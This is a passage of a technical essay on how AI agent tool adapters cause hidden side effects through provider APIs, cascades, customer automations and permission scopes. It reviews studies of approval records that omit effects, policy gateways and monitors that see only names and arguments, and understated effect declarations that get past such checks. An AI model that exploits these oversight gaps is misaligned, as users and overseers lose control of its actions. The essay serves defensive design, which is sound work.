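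The engineer who wrote the change had tested it locally and several others had reviewed it, but nobody noticed what CASCADE would do. Cached copies of the data then hid the loss for about half an hour. Linear restored a backup from earlier that morning and replayed later changes, recovering over 99% of the data within 36 hours. No agent was involved, but an adapter that "clears a table" with this command would have the same effect.

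### Rules in the provider's code

A database's owner can read the foreign keys that can make one write set off another. When such a rule is in the provider's code, an adapter's author can learn about it only from the documentation and experiments, as with the Railway call that deleted a volume's backups.

Stripe, a payments company, states in *Delete a customer* that the call permanently deletes a customer, removes the card details and immediately cancels any active subscriptions. The call takes no parameters, so an adapter can't ask Stripe to leave the subscriptions alone or to refuse the deletion if there are any. The response contains the customer's identifier and "deleted: true", but nothing about subscriptions.

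Stripe's *Cancel a subscription* explains that after a cancellation, charges already waiting for the next invoice still go through at the end of the period unless someone deletes them. That page covers cancelling a subscription directly, so an author who needs to know what happens to those charges when the customer is also deleted should test it.

Similar calls in other services behave differently. *Delete a customer*, from the subscription management service Chargebee, says that the call schedules a permanent deletion for a few minutes later and requires the customer to have no parent or child accounts. The newsletter service Buttondown warns that deleting a subscriber does not cancel the Stripe subscription behind it, so a reader could be removed from the mailing list and still be charged. If delete_customer is meant to end all charges, an adapter for Buttondown has to cancel the Stripe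 subscription as well as send the delete call. An adapter for Stripe has a different problem if delete_customer is meant to leave subscriptions alone, because Stripe's delete call cancels them.

### Ownership between objects

Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, stores its rule in the objects themselves. A Deployment describes a program and how many copies should run. It owns a ReplicaSet, which owns the Pods, the running copies. Each dependent object carries a reference to its owner, and Kubernetes' *Garbage Collection* describes how the system uses these references to clean up after a deletion. The caller can choose among three policies:

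- **Background**, the default, deletes the owner immediately and the dependents afterwards.
- **Foreground** marks the owner for deletion, deletes the dependents it knows about, and then deletes the owner.
- **Orphan** deletes the owner and leaves the dependents in place.

An adapter that omits the policy gets the background cascade. If it checks for side effects right after the call, it may detect none because every Pod is still running. With foreground deletion, the owner stays visible until the process finishes, so the adapter can wait for it to disappear. Even then, the system may miss a dependent created during the deletion, leaving it to outlast the owner for a while.

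Orphan removes only the named object, but that doesn't make it safe for every action. Kubernetes' *Use Cascading Deletion in a Cluster* shows that the Pods keep running after the Deployment is gone. This would be correct for an action defined only as removing the Deployment's description, but an action called stop_program would leave the program running. The adapter's author can't pick a policy until the language specifies what should happen to the Pods.

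### Rules that customers write

A company's administrators can often add rules to a provider's service that apply to every call, including an adapter's. Salesforce, which stores companies' sales data, runs a fixed sequence of steps whenever a record is saved. *Triggers and Order of Execution*, from Salesforce's documentation, lists them. Towards the end, Salesforce may save the record's parent and grandparent, and it re-evaluates sharing rules that depend on the record's contents, so an update to one field can change who has access to the record. After committing the changes, it sends emails and starts queued jobs. Salesforce skips nine of the steps when a save sets off another save of the same kind, so a change tested directly may have different effects when another save sets it off.

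In one logged example from *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026), a single update led to 88 recorded changes in four tables. The test environment was built on ServiceNow, a platform for running a company's IT support, and contained 55 active workflows and more than 4,000 smaller "business rules". Gupta and colleagues had removed many of the technical tables, in which some actions caused hundreds of further changes.

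Two of their workflows show how rules can combine. One lowers a user's clearance by one level if they have more than three assets after receiving a new one. The other runs when a user's clearance changes and takes away every asset that requires a higher level than they now have. Assigning someone a monitor could therefore cause them to lose their laptop, while the API response reports only that the assignment succeeded.

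Gupta and colleagues gave four leading models from late 2025 a set of 50 tasks designed to set off such hidden violations. The models completed 2% to 8% of the tasks without breaking a constraint when they had only the tools' replies, and 14% to 30% when they had a log of every database change. These agents chose freely among 108 tools, and current models may well do better. But an adapter receives the same replies as those agents, and without the log it has no better way of detecting the missing laptop.

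Some rules have effects outside the provider. When something in an account changes, Stripe creates an event and sends it to the destinations the account's owner has configured, which is known as a webhook, so deleting a customer can start a program on another company's server.

Dataverse, Microsoft's business database, lets a caller switch customers' rules off. Microsoft's *Bypass custom Dataverse logic* describes a parameter that skips custom rules for one operation. An adapter could use it to keep a deletion from setting off refunds, but there are drawbacks:

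- The account needs a special privilege that only system administrators have by default, so the adapter would hold a more powerful credential in order to do less.
- The parameter doesn't skip Microsoft's own rules. If one of those changes another record, the custom rules for that record still run.
- Automations built in Power Automate need a different parameter. According to Microsoft's *Bypass Power Automate Flows*, their owners get no notice that the call skipped them.

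Skipping a rule also has consequences: if the rule would have recorded the deletion for the company's auditors, their records will be incomplete. For most adapters, a query that lists the custom steps registered for a given operation is more useful than the ability to skip them. An adapter can run the query before the call to check whether anyone has added a step.

JavaScript packages can include install hooks, which are scripts that run when someone installs the package. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced that version 12 of the installer npm no longer runs these scripts from a project's dependencies unless the project has explicitly allowed them. npm skips the others and lists them at the end for review. Scripts that the project itself defines can still run.

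### What an approved command leaves out

Install hooks are one of the mechanisms in *Agent Approval Laundering* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents that ask for permission before running a command. The study compared the record of each approval with what happened afterwards. These agents ran commands directly, without an action language, but an approved command, much like a named action, doesn't show its consequences.

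Their coverage condition resembles the upper limit on a faithful adapter. Let p be the approval record, Rep(p) the kinds of effect it lists, C the set of all executions the approved command could lead to, and Eff(τ) the kinds of effect that occur in execution τ. The record covers the command if

Eff(τ) ⊆ Rep(p) for every τ in C.

C depends on the command, the project's configuration files, the installed tools and the starting state. A record may list effects that never happen, but it fails the condition if it omits one that does. The effects fall into only six kinds: starting processes, changing files, changing environment settings, using the network, using containers, and using MCP tools. These categories are much coarser than an adapter needs, since "changing files" covers both creating a log and losing the lease draft.

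In the package-install example, an agent requested approval to install the dependencies of Vite, a tool for building websites. The approval record named the exact command and listed one kind of effect, starting a process. The installer then ran a hook that the project had configured and wrote a file to the workspace, so the record was missing the "files" effect. Adding general knowledge of what install commands do closes this gap because it predicts new files, but it also predicts network use, which didn't occur in that run.

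In another case, an agent called a documentation tool through MCP, and the call also used the network. This was clear from a 123-byte configuration file, but not from the tool's name or general knowledge.

Zhang and colleagues counted the incomplete records among 111 executions, using progressively more of the information available before each one.

| Information used | All 111 | 60 purpose-built tests | 40 control runs | 11 runs of public projects |
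|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval record | 40 | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| Plus general knowledge of the command | 17 | 15 | 0 | 2 |
| Plus the project's configuration | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers used control runs to check that differences between five coding agents' records did not create gaps by themselves. Because these runs make up over a third of the total, 40 out of 111 is not an estimate of how often approvals are incomplete in practice. The figure for the public projects was 10 out of 11, but the researchers selected those projects because they contained mechanisms of this kind. The drop within each column is more reliable, and most of it comes from knowing what the command usually does.

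All of these counts come from runs that had already happened. To test prediction, Zhang and colleagues fixed their program and its predictions in advance, then ran 18 workflows from projects that were new to the program. One failed during setup. On the other 17, general knowledge of the command was enough to identify 77.0% of the effects in an average workflow, and adding configuration files raised this to 92.6%. The share of predicted effects that occurred stayed at 94.1%. The number of workflows with a perfectly predicted set of effects rose from 9 to 13. The three effects still missed were all file changes, and there are no misses if cache files are excluded. The test covered only 17 workflows and six broad labels, so the result is encouraging mainly because the predictor needed only files that were already available.

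### Why a better checker cannot fill the gap

Zhang and colleagues also prove that some gaps are impossible to manage from the record alone. The argument has three premises.

1. The policy decides using only a certain view of the request. It may choose at random, but the same view always gives the same probabilities.
2. Two executions present the same view.
3. Their effects differ in a way that calls for different decisions.

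A policy that sees only the action's name and the customer's identifier gets the same input for delete_customer on Nadia with or without the refund rule, so it must answer "allow" with the same probability in both cases. Suppose the correct decision is "allow" without the rule, when no money moves, and "ask the user" with the rule, when money does move. Always being right would require a probability of 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so no such policy can always be right in both. A policy that randomizes its answer will sometimes be wrong in each case.

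The proof implies that a more capable model with the same view wouldn't solve the problem. It may guess well if it knows that shops often automate refunds, but it can't tell which of the two shops it is dealing with.

Extra information avoids the result by breaking the second premise, but only if it differs between the two executions, as the list of registered rules does for the shop and the configuration file does for the MCP call. It must also stay true until the call runs. If a colleague adds the refund rule after the adapter has read the list, two executions can again share a view but have different effects. Zhang and colleagues therefore tie an approval to the exact contents of the files it was based on and require a new decision if those contents change.

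If the policy has no information that distinguishes the two cases, it can treat both as the worse one. It will then ask an unnecessary question before the harmless deletion, whereas the opposite mistake would issue four refunds. However, a policy that Zhang and colleagues tested asked for extra approval in 17 of the 18 workflows. In nine of the runs that went ahead, the only kinds of effects that occurred were ones the command alone would have suggested. People who see that many requests may stop reading them.

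### Where an adapter author's responsibility ends

Suppose the refund rule doesn't exist when the adapter's author tests delete_customer. Someone in accounts adds it the next day, and the agent then deletes Nadia's customer record, which triggers four refunds. The adapter has a semantic gap even though its code hasn't changed, because the definition of a faithful adapter covers every state the provider can reach, including those with new rules. Whether the author is to blame depends on whether they are responsible for handling rules added after testing.

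A promise that covered everything the call causes would match the user's losses, since four refunds cost the same whoever wrote the rule that triggered them. But no author could list all those consequences, because they have no end point. If Nadia spends her refund at a rival shop, the deletion caused that purchase too.

Another candidate boundary includes every effect the provider documents. A reviewer can check this boundary, and it fits the HTTP standard's position that a client isn't accountable for changes it did not request. In a mailing-list discussion of that passage, Rose (2017) suggested that this is probably because the client can't know what the server is doing. But no provider's manual can list the rules that its customers write, so nearly all of a company's own automations would fall outside the boundary. An author who discovered an undocumented cascade in testing could also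 ignore it. For install hooks, the boundary can be far too wide, because the manual's statement that packages may run scripts covers anything a script might do.

In their study of approvals, Zhang and colleagues use a third boundary. They follow a command's effects until the work finishes, falls idle or reaches "another independently mediated request", meaning a request that gets its own decision.

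| Later change | Everything caused | Everything documented | Until the next independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe cancels the customer's subscription | Included | Included | Included |
| The shop's rule refunds each order automatically | Included | Excluded | Included |
| An accountant approves a refund that the rule drafted | Included | Excluded | Excluded |
| The customer spends the refund elsewhere | Included | Excluded | Excluded |

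This is the best of the three because it attributes each effect to the adapter until somebody else has had a real chance to stop it. A check should count as independent only if it can refuse that particular step. Stripe's verification of the adapter's key doesn't qualify, since the key permits everything the account may do. The check also needs enough information to decide. An accountant who sees only "refund pending", and not that an agent has just deleted the customer, lacks that information, as does the policy in the proof.

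The boundary can still extend further than an author can see. When Stripe sends an event to another company's server, a program there may act on it without any check. The author can find out that the event is sent, but not what the program does with it. An author also can't see rules that don't exist yet, and it would be unreasonable to blame them for missing one. But it is reasonable to expect the adapter to detect a new rule once it exists, if the provider offers a way to look. For Dataverse, that means listing the registered steps before each call and stopping if one is unfamiliar. Whoever adds a rule is responsible for what it does to every later deletion, whether a person or an adapter makes it.

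An author could abuse this division by attaching a long list of assumptions to the promise and blaming every surprise on one of them. To prevent this, the promise should depend only on assumptions that the adapter checks or that the account's owner has agreed to maintain. Anything else belongs in P(a, s), in words the user will see, such as "may also run this account's automations". If the provider won't reveal those automations and nobody agrees to control them, the author can't honestly promise that delete_customer changes nothing else.

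## Narrowing the call before it is sent

An adapter's author can't change a provider's rules, but can choose which call to send, what to put in it and which credential to attach. The action remove_document(d) should move one document to the trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, and change nothing else. On Google Drive, an adapter can meet most of these requirements in nine lines of code.

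### The adapter, line by line

```
1  remove_document(d):
2    id = id_table[d]                        if no entry: refuse
3    f = files.get(id, supportsAllDrives = true,
           fields = "mimeType, trashed, ownedByMe, capabilities/canTrash")

if the read fails: refuse
4    if f.mimeType not in DOCUMENT_TYPES:    refuse
5    if f.trashed is not false:              refuse
6    if f.ownedByMe is not true:             refuse
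7    if f.capabilities.canTrash is not true: refuse
8    r = files.update(id, {trashed: true}, supportsAllDrives = false)
9    return r
```

To refuse is to stop without changing anything and tell the agent why.

Line 1 accepts one document and no options. If the action had a "permanent" option, the agent could set it.

Line 2 turns d into Drive's own file ID. When a search returns a document, the adapter stores the ID under a label such as doc-17, which it never reuses, and it accepts only these labels as d. A file name would be less reliable, because Drive allows two files in one folder to have the same name and somebody could rename either of them before the call runs. Accepting only these labels also keeps wildcards and other stray text from reaching the provider. According to Google, files.delete sends an HTTP DELETE request to an address ending in "files/" followed by the file's ID,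 and the call that empties the trash sends a DELETE request to "files/trash". An adapter that passed any text it received to files.delete would therefore empty the user's entire trash if d were "trash".

Line 3 reads the facts that the next four lines check. Drive returns only a default set of fields unless the caller lists others, so the adapter names the ones it needs. Setting supportsAllDrives to true lets the adapter read files in shared drives too, so it can explain a refusal instead of reporting that the file doesn't exist.

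Line 4 closes the container gap. Without it, passing a folder's ID would trash everything inside the folder. Zeng and Yang's second guard, which refuses a container when the request was for one thing inside it, has the same purpose. Line 4 also rejects shortcuts, since trashing a shortcut would leave the lease draft where it was. DOCUMENT_TYPES lists the types the adapter accepts. A list of forbidden types would work equally well today, but it would let through any new kind of container that Google introduced later.

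Line 5 blocks the call if the document is already in the trash, because some of its 30 days have passed and another call wouldn't restart the count.

Line 6 checks ownership. Google allows only the owner to trash a file in a personal Drive. Files in shared drives belong to the drive, and Google leaves ownedByMe empty for them. The adapter therefore refuses whenever ownedByMe "is not true", including when the value is missing, because a test for "is false" would let an empty value through. Line 7 then checks in Drive whether this user may trash this file, so the adapter doesn't have to work it out from roles.

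Line 8 closes the remaining gaps that depend on the choice of call. It moves the document to the trash instead of destroying it, takes a single ID and cannot accept a query, and includes only the field that should change. Drive trashes a shared-drive file only if supportsAllDrives is true, so setting it to false protects those files even if line 6 has a bug. Line 9 returns Drive's response.

Some effects remain. When Drive permanently deletes the document after 30 days, everyone else loses access too, without another API call. The promise has to cover this and the possibility that it happens sooner because the user or another program empties the trash. Someone could transfer the document to a new owner between lines 3 and 8, though Drive would probably then reject the call. The code also doesn't stop a company's own automation from reacting to trashed files.

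The adapter also blocks many legitimate actions, including any on documents in a shared drive. Supporting those documents requires a separate rule, because ownedByMe is never true for them.

### A credential that makes errors fail

Suppose the adapter's author writes files.delete on line 8 by mistake and the reviewers miss it. The lease draft passes every check, so the call will delete it permanently unless the credential lacks permission to do so. Jarmak (2026) observes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that the damage an agent can do depends on what its permissions allow, and that a warning in its prompt removes none of those permissions. A comment in an adapter's code doesn't remove any either.

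Gmail's permissions can prevent an accidental permanent deletion. Google's services divide access into scopes, each covering certain operations, and a token carries the scopes the user has granted. According to Google, the scope gmail.modify lets a program read, write and send mail, but not permanently delete messages without going through the trash. Bypassing the trash requires the scope for full access to the mailbox. If an adapter for remove_message has a gmail.modify token and a bug makes it send the permanent deletion, Gmail rejects the call, the message stays in the mailbox and the user sees an error.

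Drive's permissions are broader than the action. Google lists both drive and drive.file as scopes that let a program move a file to the trash, and both also authorise files.delete. A token with either scope can therefore permanently delete a document that remove_document is supposed to keep for 30 days. Using drive.file still helps, because it covers only files that the user has created or opened with the program. Emptying the trash requires the full drive scope, so the accident with the word "trash" would fail under drive.file. But the agent also can't tidy up old files that the user has never opened with it.

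Other providers divide permissions differently. DigitalOcean's *database:delete* documents a scope for deleting one type of resource, and Railway's *Public API* describes a token limited to one environment. Amazon's S3 storage service has separate permissions for deleting an object and for deleting a stored version of it.

| Credential | Error it stops | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail token with gmail.modify | Permanently deleting a message | Sending mail as the user |
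| Drive token with drive.file | Emptying the trash | Permanently deleting any file it covers |
| S3 permission to delete objects but not versions | Destroying a stored version by its ID | Hiding any object it covers |
| DigitalOcean token without database:delete | Deleting a database when the action was meant for something else | Whatever its other scopes allow |
| Railway project token | Deleting a volume in another environment | Destructive calls in its own environment |

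The protection in S3 also depends on whether the bucket, S3's container for objects, keeps versions. If it does, an ordinary delete adds a marker that hides the object, and the content survives. AWS's *Deleting objects from versioning-suspended buckets* explains that once someone suspends versioning, the marker can replace an object's unversioned copy, and that copy's content is lost. The adapter's code and permissions are the same in both cases, so the adapter should check the bucket's versioning setting before each deletion.

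Choosing the smallest sufficient permission can be difficult. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, analysed the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish, using tasks generated from those tables. About 30% of the tasks on Microsoft Graph, the API for Microsoft's office and directory services, had no single smallest permission, because two or more were sufficient and each allowed something the others did not. For Google, the figure was 3.2%. Microsoft also rates permissions from 1 to 4, but the rating can hide large differences. An application that lists and creates permission grants can use one permission that reaches 11 endpoints or another that reaches 355, and Microsoft rates both 4.

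In one of Xu's Google examples, a program needs to read information about projects in BigQuery, a data-analysis service, and either of two scopes would allow this. One covers 286 operations in 10 services and includes writes, while the other covers 565 operations in 27 services but only reads. An adapter's author can choose between them by considering whether unwanted writes or unwanted reads would do more harm. If the adapter handles data that it must not alter, the read-only scope is better, even though it covers more operations and services. The author should make this choice rather than leave it to the agent. When Xu gave six leading models a range of sufficient permissions, 22% of the time they chose one when another was as safe or safer on all four measures of risk.

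*Beyond OAuth* (2026) traces the coarseness to the design of OAuth, the standard behind most of these tokens. According to the paper, a scope specifies an operation but not its targets, so the server can't distinguish the deletion a user wanted from any other deletion the scope allows.

If the provider has no suitable permission, the author can enforce the restriction with a second small program, a forwarder. It holds the Drive token and forwards only requests that update one file with "trashed: true" and nothing else. The adapter has no token, so if it mistakenly sends files.delete, the forwarder blocks the request. The forwarder is trusted code too, but it can be much shorter than the adapter, and a document is lost only if both are wrong.

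### What a check on names and arguments misses

A policy check between the agent and the adapter can also narrow a call. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced one such check, AgentCore Policy, in March. It runs in a gateway that every tool call must pass through, and its rules are written in Cedar, a policy language from AWS. In an example from AWS, an agent asks for a refund of 450 on order 12345. The gateway turns this into a request that contains the caller's identity, the tool's name, the gateway's name and the two arguments, and Cedar allows or denies the request.

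In *Agent Safety is a Box*, AWS engineer Brooker argues for this approach with the example of a rule that lets one refund agent issue refunds of less than 500. The rule runs outside the model, so it guarantees that limit whatever a malicious email persuades the model to do, and it takes little effort to add.

But such a rule can use only the tool's input as context, according to AWS's *Schema constraints*, so a refund of 450 passes whether the order cost 600 or 30. Brooker also describes a better policy, under which a refund can't exceed the purchase price and each order gets only one refund. The arguments in the example include neither the price nor earlier refunds, so something else has to look them up. In AgentCore, an "interceptor" could do this. HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes interceptors as custom code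 that runs before or after each tool call. An interceptor that reads the order's history needs as much trust as an adapter.

Even a rule with the full order history would not see what the tool does. Take two adapters for remove_document, one that sends the update on line 8 and one that sends files.delete. The gateway receives this in both cases:

caller: the user; tool: remove_document; input: d = doc-17.

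Identical requests must get the same answer, as in the proof by Zhang and colleagues, even though one adapter leaves the draft in the trash and the other permanently deletes it.

Brooker concedes in a footnote that the tools must not have unexpected side effects, but considers much of this work done, because cloud services already assume that clients are hostile and strictly limit their access. Those limits protect other customers but do little for the account's owner. In the PocketOS case, Railway deleted a volume that belonged to the same account as the token.

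*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) narrows the policy to the current request. Its gateway turns the user's message into a short-lived "certificate" that lists the kinds of action, the resources and the largest effect the request justifies. If the user writes "delete record rec-123 because it is a duplicate", the certificate allows the agent to delete that record after a preview of the impact, but a call that names rec-124 fails. The gateway also hides tools that the request doesn't need.

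In 306 trials with language models on synthetic tasks, the system completed no unsafe action. It accepted some requests that went beyond what the user had asked, at rates between 9% and 27%, but only as drafts that nobody carried out. Removing those drafts made the system considerably less useful.

Unlike the Cedar rule, this design includes effects. The gateway estimates the effect ê of a call and compares it with the certificate. Zhu and Wang prove that an executed call stays within the user's request if the certificate is correct and

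e_real ≤ ê,

meaning that the real effect is no larger than the estimate. This is the upper limit on a faithful adapter, E ⊆ P, in different notation. The proof takes it as a premise, and the threat model assumes that adapters declare their effects conservatively, so an understated declaration would get past this gateway as it did past Agenra's monitor.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) takes a simpler approach. A human operator assigns each consequential tool a class of effect, such as deletion or cancellation. The system denies a call unless the user's request authorises that class, and it checks the target separately. A request for a summary could then never lead to a deletion, whatever the arguments. But the classification is only as reliable as the operator's understanding of the tool's documentation.

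*Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches a tool's code for every operation that touches files or the network. In the paper's example, this analysis finds that a tool described as writing a file also sends usage statistics over the network. Tool developers then wrap each such operation in a small sandbox that enforces limits when the tool runs, such as allowing writes only inside one folder. The analysis also verifies that no operation has escaped its sandbox. In three test scenarios, combining the analysis with sandboxes was the only one of four methods that allowed all the intended actions and blocked all the others.

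However, this analysis isn't detailed enough for an adapter. Adam and colleagues note that it can't cover web APIs and that their prototype can restrict web access only by domain. Both versions of line 8 contact the same Google address, so for both, including the one that destroys the draft, the analysis would correctly report that remove_document uses the network to reach Drive. Distinguishing them requires a description of what each Drive call does. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that the check will block legitimate work if the description lists effects that can't happen, and will miss possible effects that the description omits. A correct description can also go out of date while the tool's name and arguments stay the same.

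### Imitating another system's rules

Programmers have tried before to control a complicated system from a wrapper around it. *Traps and Pitfalls* (Garfinkel, 2003) recounts the building of Janus, a sandbox that sat between an untrusted program and a Unix operating system. Janus intercepted system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file or use the network, and checked them against a policy. MIT's *6.1810 2025 Lecture 7* (2025) still uses the paper to show students why this was difficult.

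One policy let a web server receive traffic on port 80 over one basic internet protocol, TCP, but not over another, UDP. Janus recorded the type of each socket, a program's endpoint for network traffic, when the program created it. A program could open socket 6 for UDP and socket 7 for TCP, close 7, and then use a call named dup2 to make 7 a copy of 6. Janus still had socket 7 recorded as TCP, so it let the program use UDP on port 80. Experienced Unix programmers wrote this code and several other people read it, but the error remained for years, until a rewrite. The fix was to ask the operating system for the socket's type instead of keeping a record of it.

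Janus also had its own code for working out which file a path such as "../foo" refers to, and that code was wrong too. Garfinkel replaced it with a call to the operating system's routine, which shortened the policy engine by several hundred lines.

Forbidding dangerous calls one at a time worked no better. Garfinkel considered several ways to stop programs from changing which file a link points to between the check and the access. A ban on creating links to protected files didn't cover links that already existed. A ban on creating or renaming any link still let a program rename the folder that contained one. Refusing to open links also failed, because a link could be in the middle of a path. These failures are a good reason for an adapter to send one known call instead of any call that isn't on a list of bad ones.

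An adapter has the same weakness wherever its own code predicts what the provider will do. Line 7 avoids this by checking Drive's canTrash field, which shows whether the user may trash the file. The field doesn't cover the consequences of trashing it, so line 8 relies on the author's belief that trashing a document affects only that document and can be undone for 30 days.

The adapter's author has an easier job than Garfinkel in one respect. Garfinkel had to deal with programs that could try any sequence of calls to find one that Janus handled incorrectly, whereas an agent confined to an action language has no equivalent of dup2. But Garfinkel could put code inside the operating system, and an adapter's author can't do that with Drive. Google can also change Drive for everyone at once, as it did with inherited permissions in February 2026, while an operating system changes when its owner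 installs an update.

The author can't avoid every prediction, but some wrong predictions do more harm than others. If Google renames a document type, line 4 rejects documents it used to accept, which is annoying but harmless. If Google cuts the time in the trash from 30 days to 7, the adapter keeps running as before and users lose documents they expected to recover. Garfinkel recommends writing such assumptions down, because programmers rarely state them and later versions of the system can break them. Assumptions that fail silently need the most frequent testing.

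### When no call is narrow enough

Suppose users want dissolve_folder(f), which removes a folder but keeps its documents by moving them to the parent folder. Drive has no single call for this, and trashing the folder also trashes the documents inside. The author has four options.

The adapter can **build the action from several calls**. It lists what is in the folder, moves each document to the parent, lists the folder again, and trashes it if it is empty. When this works, users get exactly the action they want. But if the third of five moves fails, the documents are split between two places. If a colleague adds a file after the second listing, that file goes to the trash with the folder. The moved documents also take on the parent's permissions, so each move needs file_into's test for new readers. The credential must allow moving documents as well as trashing a folder, so a bug in the adapter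 can do more damage.

The order of the calls can limit the harm. If the agent moves the documents first, an interruption leaves some of them in an unexpected folder but none in the trash. The steps should also be safe to repeat. Jarmak notes that a program can crash after a provider has made a change but before the program has recorded it, and recommends saving an identifier for each operation beforehand so that a retry can use the same one. Repeating a move does no harm because the document is already in the parent folder, but repeating an email sends the recipient a second copy.

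A policy that checks each call separately can cause the same kind of interruption. Adam and colleagues warn that a refusal late in a sequence leaves earlier changes in place, and suggest treating the sequence as a transaction, in which either everything happens or nothing does. Shivakumar and colleagues' Agenra rolls nothing back when a tool fails after approval. Few providers let a caller group calls into a transaction, so the adapter should at least run all its checks before making the first change.

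The author can broaden the action to match the call, for example by replacing dissolve_folder with an action that "moves the folder and everything in it to the trash". This takes one call and can't be left half finished. However, users may approve it without realising how much is in the folder, a risk the language can reduce by showing the number of documents. The new action is also useless to anyone who wanted to keep those documents. A broader description works better for deleting a Stripe customer, because "also cancels any subscriptions" is short, always true, and easy to understand.

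**Leaving the action out** prevents the gap, but the user then has to dissolve the folder by hand. This is reasonable for a rare task. If the task is common, people may respond by giving the agent a general tool for web requests, which would let it make any Drive call. Leaving out an action can also be unsafe in itself. Garfinkel found that when a sandbox blocked programs from dropping privileges, several kept running with those privileges. Similarly, if the agent's language has no action for revoking access, the agent can't remove a stranger's access to the document.

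**Asking the provider for a better call.** A call that dissolved a folder in one indivisible step would sacrifice neither safety nor usefulness, but the adapter's author can't make the provider add one and may wait years for it. Railway changed its API within a week of the PocketOS deletion, but that incident had drawn wide attention. Even an improvement can break an adapter. For example, the delay that Abdelwahab announced would break an adapter for an action that must erase a customer's data immediately.

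Building dissolve_folder from several calls is defensible because each intermediate state leaves the documents intact and a retry can finish the job. It would not be defensible for an action that moved money or sent messages between its steps. In that case, the author should widen the promise to include the extra effects if they fit in a sentence the user will understand, and otherwise leave the action out until the provider offers something narrower.

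## Checks during and after the call, and undo

Even if an adapter lists a folder's contents just before trashing it, the folder can change between the two requests. For example, the folder Flat could change after dissolve_folder has moved every document out of it but before dissolve_folder removes it.

| Time | Event | Contents of Flat |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00.0 | The adapter lists Flat | Nothing |
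| 10:00:00.3 | A colleague uploads the signed lease | The signed lease |
| 10:00:00.5 | The adapter sends the call that trashes Flat | The signed lease |
| 10:00:00.7 | The provider reports success | In the trash, with the signed lease inside |

Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race. *Mind the Gap* (2025) defines it for agents as reading state in one step and acting on it in a later step, after someone else has changed that state. Listing the folder again would shorten the interval between the check and the use but not remove it.

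### Conditional requests

To close the interval, the provider has to check the resource as part of the deletion. Many providers give each version of a resource a label called an ETag. If Flat's tag is 7 when the adapter reads it, the adapter can send the delete call with the header "If-Match: 7". If the tag has become 8 by the time the call arrives, the provider returns error 412 and deletes nothing.

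According to Box's *Ensure consistency with headers*, the file-storage company supports this header for deleting files and folders but not for preventing moves. Microsoft's *driveitem delete* documents the same option for OneDrive. The header is optional in both services, so an adapter that omits it sends an unconditional delete.

Neither page specifies whether adding a file to a folder changes the folder's tag. If the tag covers only the folder's own details, such as its name, the tag stays at 7 after the colleague's upload and the signed lease still goes to the trash. The adapter's author can test this by reading the tag, adding a file and reading the tag again, then doing the same with a file in a subfolder.

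A tag can also cover too much. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that wants to promote a validated data snapshot. A routine audit note and a failed validation both change the snapshot's version, so a version check blocks the promotion either way, although only the failed validation makes promotion unsafe. They recommend testing the relevant fact at the moment of the write.

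Box has a test of this kind for folders. According to Box's *Delete Folder*, the call returns an error if the folder isn't empty, unless the caller sets the "recursive" parameter. An adapter that never sets it would not delete Flat or the signed lease, whatever the tag covers. It could still remove an empty folder that someone had just renamed. The adapter would still need to know the customer's settings, which determine whether Box moves the folder to the trash or permanently deletes it.

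### Previews

When a person has to approve an action, the interval can last for hours. A preview, or dry run, lists what a call would change without changing it. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a design that includes previews, which the authors used for 85 tools in a business system. In this design, a tool can support up to six operations: searching for an object, resolving ambiguous matches, previewing the change, executing it, verifying the result, and recovering from an error.

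The preview returns the projected changes and a risk level. The level rises if the action affects more than ten objects, and again if it cannot be undone. If the level exceeds a threshold, the system suspends the request, saves its parameters and waits for approval. Pan and Hou's protocol requires a preview for tools with irreversible effects and makes it optional for other tools.

The saved parameters identify Flat but not its contents. If the preview shows an empty folder at 10:00 and a manager approves the deletion at noon, the call will act on whatever Flat contains at noon. If the folder's ETag changes whenever its contents change, the adapter can avoid this by saving the ETag from the preview and sending it with the call. When deleting several documents, the adapter can save the identifiers of the documents the manager saw and delete only those documents.

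A preview can also be wrong from the start. If the tool's own code predicts the changes, it has to imitate the provider's behavior, and it will miss any automation it wasn't written to handle. A dry run by the provider should be more accurate, but it may still leave out triggers, emails and calls to other companies' servers, since those would have real effects.

### Carrying an approval through to the provider's answer

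*AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) describes a system that tracks an approval until the provider's final result is known. In the paper's example, the user approves a single reimbursement email with a fixed sender, recipient and attachment.

1. The user signs a list of approved effects. Trusted code builds the request and ties it to one transaction.
2. The system reserves one use of the approval and issues a permit that works once.
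3. The part of the system that holds the credential claims the permit. If two processes try to claim it, only one can succeed.
4. Before sending, the system reloads the request and compares it with a fingerprint of the approved one, so nobody can swap the recipient or attachment. If the approval depends on data that could change, the provider has to check the approved version, for example with an ETag.
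5. A definite result closes the transaction. If no response arrives, the reservation stays in use while the system looks up the outcome.

Suppose the provider never responds and a lookup doesn't find the email. The original request may still be on its way, so a replacement could result in two emails. AID-Guard permits one replacement, and only after the provider has confirmed that the original had no effect and will block it if it arrives later. Tong and colleagues call this block a "delivery fence". The replacement uses the original reservation, so the guarantee for a reservation r is

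|E(r)| ≤ 1,

where E(r) is the set of effects produced under r, each being one indivisible change at the provider. This guarantee requires a provider that can permanently cancel a request, report its final state and keep that record long enough. With other providers, the system neither retries nor replaces a request whose outcome is unclear, and someone has to establish what happened.

Tong and colleagues ran 210 trials in Stripe's test mode, with 30 in each of seven groups, including exact repeats, duplicate deliveries and attempts to bypass authentication. All 210 had the outcomes specified in advance. In 30 further trials, a confirmation and a cancellation of the same payment overlapped. The payment was cancelled every time, so these trials include no case in which it went through first.

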